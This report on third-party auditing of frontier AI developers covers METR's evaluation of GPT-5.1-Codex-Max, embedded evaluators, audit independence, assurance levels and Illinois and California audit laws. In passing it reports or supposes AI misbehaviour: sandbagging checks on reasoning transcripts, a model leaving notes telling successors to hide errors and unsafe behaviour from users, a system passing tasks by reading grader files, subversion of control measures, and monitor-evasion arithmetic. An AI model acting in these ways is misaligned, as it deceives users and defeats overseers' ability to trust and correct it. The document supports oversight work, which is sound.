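A November 2025 report by METR shows how these limits affect a real assessment. METR assessed two dangers from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, and its successors over the next six months. One was that they could speed up AI research more than tenfold. The other was "rogue replication", in which a system gets and defends the resources it needs to run without human control. METR didn't assess the model's alignment or the risk of misuse.

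METR measured a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. This was in line with the trend for earlier models. An aggressive projection of the trend gave 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR thought even 20 hours would be too short for either danger. To check how far its own choices might have lowered the result, METR left out seven faulty tasks and counted cheating as success. This raised the horizon to about 5 hours 15 minutes, which didn't change the conclusion.

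METR could make those checks with its own records. For other parts of the argument, it had to rely on statements from OpenAI, which it says it did not independently verify:

| OpenAI's assurance | Why METR needed it | What could have helped check it |
|---|---|---|
| It had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities | Low scores would otherwise be misleading | Fine-tuning and training records |
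| It had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Harmless-looking reasoning would otherwise mean little | Training records |
| It had shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically | METR's harness might otherwise understate the model | Internal tools and interviews |
| It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results | OpenAI's own tests might show more ability | Full internal test reports |
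| It did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work | The model might otherwise interfere with the evidence | Internal deployment records |

The model's written reasoning mattered because a low score can mean that a model can't do a task or that it chose not to. METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning and found no sign that the model had considered sandbagging. An automatic monitor flagged seven runs, but a manual check showed these were false alarms. This evidence is useful but limited. Even with perfect detection, finding nothing in 81 transcripts is compatible with a sandbagging rate of up to about 3.6%, and the monitor had caught only 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test. The transcripts also didn't cover all the runs behind the time horizon.

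The value of this evidence also depends on OpenAI's assurance about training. If training had taught the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning, more transcripts wouldn't have helped. METR would have learned more from records of what the training rewarded than from many more runs.

The whole evaluation also took only two weeks, about half the time the EU code considers appropriate. METR received an early version of the model on 4 November and the final one on 7 November. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected the final version and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

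METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. According to METR, both sides informally understood that the review was to check for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions because of it. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the report as robust formal oversight. The report is fairly good evidence that the model's abilities were on trend, since results on other benchmarks were consistent with this, but it is weaker evidence for anything that depended on OpenAI's assurances.

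### Assessing training as well as the finished model

Outside evaluators usually receive a model late in development, often shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some of the worst risks, because developers may use a model internally long before the public can. For instance, a misaligned model could try to corrupt the training of its successor. Apollo adds that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

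Testing a finished model shows how it behaves on the test, but not what its training rewarded. Suppose a faulty grader gave the model higher marks when it hid its errors. The training records would show this even if the finished model hid errors only in situations no tester tried. Something similar seems to have happened during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* cites OpenAI's findings that the model began leaving notes advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

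Apollo Research wants third parties to assess training runs directly. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about a model, all concerning subversion, meaning attempts to undermine the measures that align or control the model or its successors:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert these measures.
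- Strong tests found no tendency to do so.
- The model never tried it while the company was using it internally.
- Monitors would detect reasoning about subversion.

To check the claim about training, outsiders would need to see the training data and rewards, and to test versions of the model from different stages of training. They could then look for when a behaviour appeared and what the training was rewarding at the time.

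Developers could object, with some justification, that they know their own systems better than any outside auditor. METR had to rely on OpenAI to warn it about the bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Casper and colleagues note that even fine-tuning a model may require settings that its developer spent weeks or months finding. Auditors who don't know a training run well could waste time on harmless oddities.

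But the people who designed a reward may share the mistaken assumption that made it faulty, and they have deadlines to meet. Auditors should interview them because of what they know, but they shouldn't be the only ones checking. One of the new assessments should provide some evidence on this, because METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misaligned behaviour, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. If METR finds little that OpenAI didn't already know, the objection will look stronger.

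### Risks from the components around a model

Even a complete assessment of a model and its training would leave out the monitors, permissions and procedures around it. For example, suppose that a model attempts something harmful in a share q of its tasks. The company's monitor covers a share c of all tasks and catches a share d of the attempts it covers. The share of tasks with an undetected attempt is then

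u = q(1 − cd).

If q is 1 in 10,000, c is 80% and d is 90%, 28 attempts per million tasks go undetected. Extending the monitor to every task would reduce that to 10, with no change to the model. Auditors who examine only the model can estimate q but not c, and they can't learn much about d without testing the real monitor. They also can't tell whether anyone acts on an alarm.

The components can make a model safer or more dangerous. A model that rarely attempts harm may still be a serious risk if it can change its own monitor. A less reliable model may do little harm if it has no network access and a person approves its actions. Auditors therefore need to know the permissions of each internal version as well as those of the public product.

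METR tried a broader assessment in early 2026, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Instead of judging a single model before release, METR looked at the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning.

### What wider access costs

Developers worry most about theft and leaks. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and deeper access might let someone reconstruct some of its weights. Criminals could use knowledge of how to get past a filter. Auditors who work for several companies could also carry ideas from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly hire one another's researchers.

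Auditors can run their analyses on the developer's servers through a remote interface, which can reduce the risk of theft because they don't copy the weights. Developers have already offered fine-tuning this way. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given the UK and US government institutes access to several versions of their filters. But Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried full white-box access to a closed model.

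Other technical remedies are less developed. One proposal is for auditors to write their tests using a mock model and mock data, and for the developer to then run them on the real model. This would work less well when one result determines what to test next. Secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments, can keep each side's secrets from the other, but they still require everyone to be online at the same time. Cryptographic proofs can show that a developer ran a computation correctly, but they are too inefficient for large computations.

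Working on site is simpler. The International Atomic Energy Agency has over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, each sent a researcher to OpenAI for a three-week pilot. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They were escorted on site, and the devices they used never left the building. The pilot shows that this arrangement can work for two people, although escorting a larger team for months would take much more staff time.

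Legal remedies are the most familiar. Auditors sign confidentiality agreements and get temporary accounts with access only to what they need, and logs record which files they open. Financial auditors already work under similar rules. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. A developer can save staff time by appointing one person to deal with the auditors and by adopting a common standard, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate every term.

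Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers can probably manage these risks. That seems likely for AL2, but the evidence comes largely from other industries, and a developer can't take back a stolen model. Full access to the weights requires tighter security than a contract alone can provide.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like that of its employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. By late November, both companies had announced their first arrangements. The table shows the main ones:

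| Evaluator | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with internal access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | A narrow investigation |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert alignment or control measures | Six people for four months, with agreed models, periods and questions |
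| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, and later OpenAI's monitors | Freedom to set priorities within the agreed run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for the findings |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected tests |

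Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and METR in the highest, while evaluators in the middle tier receive more information than those in the lowest. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks, although Anthropic chose its own inspectors.

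METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. The architecture could matter to an audit. METR assumed that OpenAI had made no risky changes to the architecture of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max when it reached its conclusion about that model. If a new design let a model do more of its thinking without writing it down, its written reasoning would be less informative, and METR might have to rely on Anthropic's assurance that it hadn't made such a change.

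OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. It can withhold information from Apollo Research for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI decides on any request for more access and that the pilot is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Goodfire's researchers will study the internals of closed models, which goes further than the outside evaluations Charnock and colleagues surveyed, but their work is closer to technical help for OpenAI than to an audit.

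The limits on which employees evaluators can talk to may matter most. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. That could discourage employees with the most worrying information from coming forward. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, also objects that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

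Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms don't meet Altman's pledge. He seems right, since an employee could normally talk to colleagues without asking permission. The pilots should still produce evidence that outsiders couldn't get before, particularly about training. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but haven't settled the details.

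## What makes an audit's findings credible and useful: independence, reporting and consequences

An audit is informative only if its result could have been different and readers can see how the auditor reached it, and it is useful only if someone will act on it. Evaluators inside a company may find a serious fault, but their work does little good if outsiders can't interpret the report or nobody at the company has to respond to it.

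### Two audits of one model

Suppose a company is about to release a model that it claims can't break into small firms' websites without expert help. In the first of two imaginary audits, the company has already fixed the release date, and it picks 40 tasks that the model failed in internal tests. The model fails them again when the auditor runs them, and the company announces that an independent auditor found no evidence of serious risk.

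In the second audit, the auditor writes 40 new tasks and checks that a system with known hacking skills can solve most of them. Before the first run, the company and the auditor sign an agreement that the company will withhold the model if the model solves more than four tasks, and that the auditor will publish the result either way.

A rough calculation shows the difference. Let releasing a safe model be worth 10 to society, releasing a dangerous one −100, and holding a model back 0. If there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous (q = 5%), releasing it without an audit is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 on average. Let s be the chance that the audit catches a dangerous model, f the chance that it wrongly fails a safe one, and a the chance that the company holds the model back after a failure. The audit then adds

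V = a × [q × s × 100 − (1 − q) × f × 10].

If s is 90%, f is 10% and a is 100%, the second audit adds 4.5 − 0.95 = 3.55. The first adds nothing, because s and a are both zero. Better tasks alone wouldn't improve the first audit, because the company would release the model even if it failed. A firm promise to act on the result wouldn't help by itself either, because the model can't fail the current test.

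The company may not want the better audit. If it bears only a tenth of the harm from a dangerous model, the 100 in the formula becomes 10 and the second audit is worth 0.45 − 0.95 = −0.5 to it. The first audit would be better for the company, which is a good reason not to let companies design their own audits.

### Who chooses, pays and edits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) draws on other industries to propose rules for auditing the most advanced AI developers. Companies that choose their own auditors can look for lenient ones. An auditor's fee shouldn't depend on the result, but even when it doesn't, an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to please the client. The paper cites the "rubber stamping" of company accounts before the 2008 financial crisis.

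Other professions often see a threat to independence when one client provides more than 10 or 15% of a firm's annual fees. AI auditors would find it hard to stay under this limit because they have few possible clients. Even an auditor with six clients paying equal fees would get about 17% of its fees from each.

Insurers, regulators or business customers could pay for audits instead, or an industry-wide levy could fund them. Insurers are attractive because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, although they have less reason to care about harms that their policies exclude. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well these alternatives work and did not recommend one. They wanted progress on the question by the end of 2026.

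Auditors who take no money from developers can still feel pressure, because developers decide whether to give them access to the next model. When Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research discussed this in a 2026 forum post on third-party risk assessment, a commenter compared the assessors' position to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that stayed quiet about fraud at Enron, a client it didn't want to lose. Shlegeris agreed the tension was concerning, but said Redwood could survive without official relationships with AI developers. Organisations whose main work is testing unreleased models depend more on that access.

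A developer can also influence an audit by limiting what it covers. An auditor who examines only the public chatbot might truthfully report that it is well protected, even if an internal version has more permissions and weaker controls. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and widen the scope if they find something unexpected. The developer should be able to correct factual errors in a draft and have its objections recorded, but not change the conclusions. METR's contract for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short of this standard because it gave OpenAI approval over the text.

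Bogen, in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, points out that people with no relationship to a company are free to criticise it but often can't see the technical details they need. She suggests working out what a moderately independent audit would need for the public to trust it, such as limits on the company's control over publication or a different source of funding. That seems more realistic than insisting on auditors with no ties to the company, at least while companies can choose whether to grant access.

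### Producing facts and analysing evidence

Shlegeris distinguishes between producing facts and analysing evidence. Tests of dangerous capabilities and attempts to break through a company's security produce facts. METR analysed evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. He thinks the two jobs probably need different skills, and that it isn't obvious why one organisation should do both. He finds it odd that papers on auditing, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, so often treat them together.

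He also expects outsiders to produce only a small share of the relevant facts when the risks are greatest. Companies would report the rest, and an outside analyst would often be several steps away from whoever made the measurement.

An outside review can make a developer's claim look more credible without testing it. Suppose a developer reports that its monitor catches 95% of harmful actions, and a reviewer agrees that the risk is low with such a monitor. Readers may think the reviewer has confirmed the 95% figure, when nobody outside the company has measured it. To prevent this, the reviewer could state whether they tested each important premise, saw records that support it, or took the developer's word for it.

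Readers face a related problem when a conclusion depends on facts missing from the report. Shlegeris provisionally calls this "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as a criticism. For example, an auditor might read confidential documents and report only that things look fine. Readers then learn something the company couldn't have credibly told them itself, but they can't check the reasoning. The term doesn't cover plain facts that readers have to take on trust, such as the number of tasks a model solved.

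Assessors also have to decide how to score a company that withholds information. Suppose four companies would score 2, 4, 6 and 8 for security if they disclosed everything, and an assessor gives 5 to any company that doesn't. The two weakest companies do better by staying silent. Giving silent companies zero removes this incentive, but a company with a good reason for secrecy then gets a score its own staff know is wrong. AI Lab Watch, a site that rates developers, ran into this problem when it gave Google a poor security rating because Google had disclosed little. According to Shlegeris, some Google DeepMind staff then found the site less credible.

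If a company refuses access without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues favour drawing a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do. An assessor could also publish two ratings, one based on what the company has demonstrated and one giving the assessor's best guess. The first would reward disclosure without making the second inaccurate.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. Unlike Charnock and colleagues' access levels, these also reflect how long the audit lasts, how much of the company it covers and whether it could detect deliberate deception. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

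| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Weeks to a few months, mostly black-box | Three weeks of testing found no reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2: moderate | Months, with grey-box access, internal documents and interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's tests, and the company followed its own release rule | Problems in areas outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
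| AAL-3: high | Several years, with white-box access to everything | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

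The level indicates only how sure the auditor is, so an AAL-3 audit could establish with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fits the description of AAL-1, since METR had two weeks and relied on several of OpenAI's assurances. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if investment began soon. AAL-4 is meant for cases such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where each side expects the other to cheat.

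A label like "AAL-2" is easier to understand than a list of contract terms, but two audits with the same label could differ a lot in quality. The levels have no error rates, so readers can't use them to calculate how often an AAL-2 audit misses a serious problem. A second auditor could repeat an audit with the same access to find out more, which Brundage and colleagues suggest as a way of inspecting auditors' work. Some of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess AI companies and would gain from more demand for audits, although its account of what each level can miss makes auditors look less reliable.

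An audit's conclusions can also become outdated quickly. A company might change a filter, give a model a new tool or send some users to a different version the week after the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to list the conditions each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion to lapse when those conditions change. They suggest reviewing a company's management once or twice a year, new releases as they happen, and the behaviour of the live system continuously.

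### The developers' objections

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit what auditors see and publish. Sensitive information could be stolen, privacy law protects some data, and export controls may prevent foreign auditors from seeing certain information. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board and sometimes to regulators, and giving the public a summary that the auditor has certified as fair. Companies may also share less if the results make them easy to rank against rivals. Shlegeris notes that METR deliberately made its *Frontier Risk Report* very hard to use for comparing companies.

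Cost is a weaker objection to audits for large companies than for small ones. A $1 million fee is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, but 20% for one that earns $5 million. The fee doesn't include the time the developer's own staff must spend preparing documents and answering questions. Brundage and colleagues accept that some start-ups might not release a product if they had to pay for even a basic audit.

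Qualified auditors are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluations of leading models, including about 15 to 20 at Apollo Research and 21 to 50 at METR. If an AAL-2 audit took ten people six months, 300 people could do 60 a year. That would be plenty for today's few leading developers, but many of these people have other work and few have every skill an audit requires. Brundage and colleagues think accounting firms, security testers and academics could fill some of the gaps. But if demand grows faster than the supply of competent auditors, audits will probably become more superficial.

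A developer could sue an auditor over a critical report that lowered its share price, and most auditors have much less money than the companies they examine. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow recognised standards. They warn against protection so broad that neither the auditor nor the developer is liable when something goes wrong.

### Three schemes for reporting

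Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard list of background information to publish with an evaluation. They based it on 25 earlier papers and refined it through interviews with people in the field. OpenAI included a shorter list in its 2026 playbook. In July 2026, a group of ten members, including the UK, the US and the European Union, issued guidance for outside evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. This table compares what each asks evaluators to report or document:

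| Item | Audit cards | OpenAI | International network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Goals, threats and expected users | The type of claim | The objective and a precise definition of what the test measures |
| System | Version, components, harness and exclusions | Model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards | Version, provider, settings, safeguards and test code |
| Budget | Computing power, time and staff | Turns, tokens, attempts, time, and cost per success where relevant | Reasoning effort and number of trials |
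| Elicitation | Harness and prompting methods | Methods, and how closely the test matches the claim | Every change to the prompts or settings, and its effect |
| Validity | Assumptions, limitations and reasons for the method | Reward hacking, refusals, contamination, sandbagging and test awareness | Cheating, test awareness and agreement between automatic and human graders |
| Statistical uncertainty | No separate item | No separate item | Standard errors or intervals |
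| Auditor | Expertise and background | Not listed | Not listed |
| Access | Type of access, documents and restrictions | Not listed | Not listed |
| Independence | Selection, payment, conflicts of interest and contract limits | Not listed | Not listed |
| Review and corrections | Reviewers, their expertise and a contact for corrections | Not listed | Not listed |
| Expiry | Changes that would make the result out of date | Not listed | Not listed |

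Of the three schemes, only audit cards cover independence properly, but the other two give more help with the measurement itself. OpenAI wants evaluators to explain how confirmed problems affected the score, so that readers can see how much the score depends on a decision such as whether to count cheating as failure. A report that combined all three schemes would be much more informative than one that followed any of them alone.

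The international network has a narrower purpose than the others. Its guidance covers automatically graded tests, mainly of capabilities, but not how to interpret the results. It also excludes tests of agents and propensities, although the network says many of the practices apply to agents.

Like METR's guidelines on elicitation, the network's guidance keeps practice tasks separate from test tasks. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80% of the tasks to tune the prompts and settings, and keeping the rest unseen for the final test. This prevents evaluators from reporting a score tuned to particular tasks, but it leaves fewer tasks for the final test. At a score of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points either way with 100 independent tasks, and about 20 points with 25. Evaluators with a small benchmark may do better to keep more of it for the final test.

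Staufer and colleagues also scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025 on how thoroughly they covered each feature of an audit card, from 0 for no information to 2 for comprehensive information. The average was 1.25 for what was evaluated and 1.15 for how, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for the integrity of the process. Seven reports included some information about access, computing power or time. Three included some information about how the organisation chose its evaluators, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, mostly for people who provided human scores for comparison. None stated when its results would become out of date.

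All three reports with information on integrity came from developers. The reports by Apollo Research, METR and the UK institute had none, although conflicts of interest matter most when an evaluator claims to be independent. The scores measure what the reports disclosed, not how good the tests were. Practice has since improved in at least one case, as METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max described its time limits and contract terms.

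### A specimen report

Here is a short report on the second imaginary audit, using items from all three schemes. All the details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | The system can't break into small firms' websites without expert help |
| System | Release candidate 3 without safety training, in two harnesses, with internet access |
| Tasks | 40 new, private websites with no active defenders. A known solution worked on each, and doing nothing passed none |
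| Budget | Five attempts per task, with 50 million tokens each |
| Result | The system broke into 12 of 40 sites at least once (30%, with a 95% interval of 18 to 45%) |
| Comparison | A system with known hacking skills broke into 31 |
| Validity | Reviewers read every successful run. The system solved two more tasks only by reading the grader's files, and these count as failures. It mentioned a test in 22% of runs |
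| Access | 20 business days, with written reasoning but no training records |
| Taken on trust | The developer states that the release version has the same abilities |
| Independence | The developer chose the auditor from a list of five. Its fee is 8% of the auditor's annual revenue and doesn't depend on the result |
| Developer's response | The tasks are easier than real websites. The auditor agrees that this may be true of sites with active defenders |
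| Conclusion | The claim is false for undefended sites. The test doesn't show how the system would do against active defenders |
| Agreed consequence | The developer will hold the model back, because it solved more than four tasks |
| Expiry | A new model version, a new tool or a larger typical budget |

A reader who disagrees with the auditor can use these entries to work out how the disagreement would affect the result. For example, counting the two cheating successes would raise the score to 14 of 40, but the decision would be the same. The report would be stronger if it included one of the websites as a test case that others could run.

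### Commitments to act

Bogen has seen developers call findings interesting and then carry on as planned. She recommends stating the consequences of an assessment before it begins. This also helps because a threshold can seem negotiable once a company knows its model has crossed it. By then, customers may be waiting and rivals may have released similar models.

Game theory gives a more general reason why evaluation does little by itself. Bob, the courier from the earlier example, gains 10 by delivering Alice's parcel and 25 by throwing it away. Suppose Alice has a chance d of discovering what he did, and he then pays a penalty F. If Bob cares only about his payoff, he has no reason to throw the parcel away as long as

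25 − d × F ≤ 10,  or  F ≥ 15/d.

If Alice would always find out, a penalty of 15 is enough. It has to be 30 if she would find out half the time, and 150 if she would find out only one time in ten. Without a penalty, Bob throws the parcel away even if Alice is certain to find out.

The same applies to a developer that could save money by skipping a safeguard. A better audit raises d, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter the developer. The penalty might be a fine, a delayed release or the loss of customers who read the report. Audits can therefore replace some harsher measures, much as a buyer who has a house inspected needs a less generous guarantee from the seller. But if the developer doubts that the auditor will do the work properly or that anyone will impose the penalty, the expected penalty falls and the audit deters less.

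### What the law requires

Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of leading AI developers when its governor signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits become compulsory a year later. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must then hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance.

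Under Illinois's frontier AI law, the auditor examines whether the developer follows its own published safety framework, as National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* explains. Developers must send the full report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and publish a redacted summary. Only the attorney general can bring civil cases to enforce the law. From 2027, the law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, which gives developers a reason to be careful about what they tell auditors.

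The law prescribes the topics a framework must cover, including danger thresholds and security, but the developer writes the framework. A company could therefore pass its audit by following undemanding rules. Such an audit can usefully show that a company keeps its promises, but someone else has to judge whether the promises are good enough. The developer also hires its own auditor, so the law leaves the main conflict of interest in place.

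Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed the bill and that the law covers any sufficiently large developer whose models people in Illinois can use. Only a handful of models were above the computing threshold in mid-2026, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Some companies will develop more than one of these models, and some models will come from companies below the revenue threshold, so the number of audits should grow more slowly than the number of models.

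California regulates the auditors instead. Two laws signed on 9 September 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813, don't require developers to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law will have to register with the state from 1 January 2029. On 18 September, the governor issued an order bringing some of the laws' deadlines forward by about a year.

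A registered auditor can't take a job if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to affect its judgement, and it can't assess its own earlier work. It also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company. Its reports must include the scope, objectives, results and supporting documents, and it must keep them for at least ten years. Auditors can apply for a higher, voluntary status as an Independent Verification Organization. The governor's order raises the possibility of placing these organisations inside leading AI companies.

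Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*) that industry can't simply "grade its own homework". The laws make it easier to find an independent auditor, but companies still decide whether to hire one. An audit may reduce a developer's legal liability, which gives developers some reason to commission one. The rules also apply only to audits of compliance with state law, so a voluntary test of whether a model can hack websites might not be covered.

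In the European Union, developers that sign the code of practice must have outsiders evaluate their models before release and while the models are on the market, if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Brundage and colleagues note that Meta and Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026. Signatories report their results to the EU's AI Office. Staufer and colleagues found that the code's third draft required outside evaluators to be checked for conflicts of interest, but didn't require developers to include those conflicts in the report.

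Governments and businesses can act on audits without waiting for these laws. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require an audit before buying AI for uses such as health care and defence. Insurers could also charge more to cover unaudited systems. These measures would put little pressure on developers that sell mainly to the public or use their most capable models only internally, so legal duties would still matter for them.
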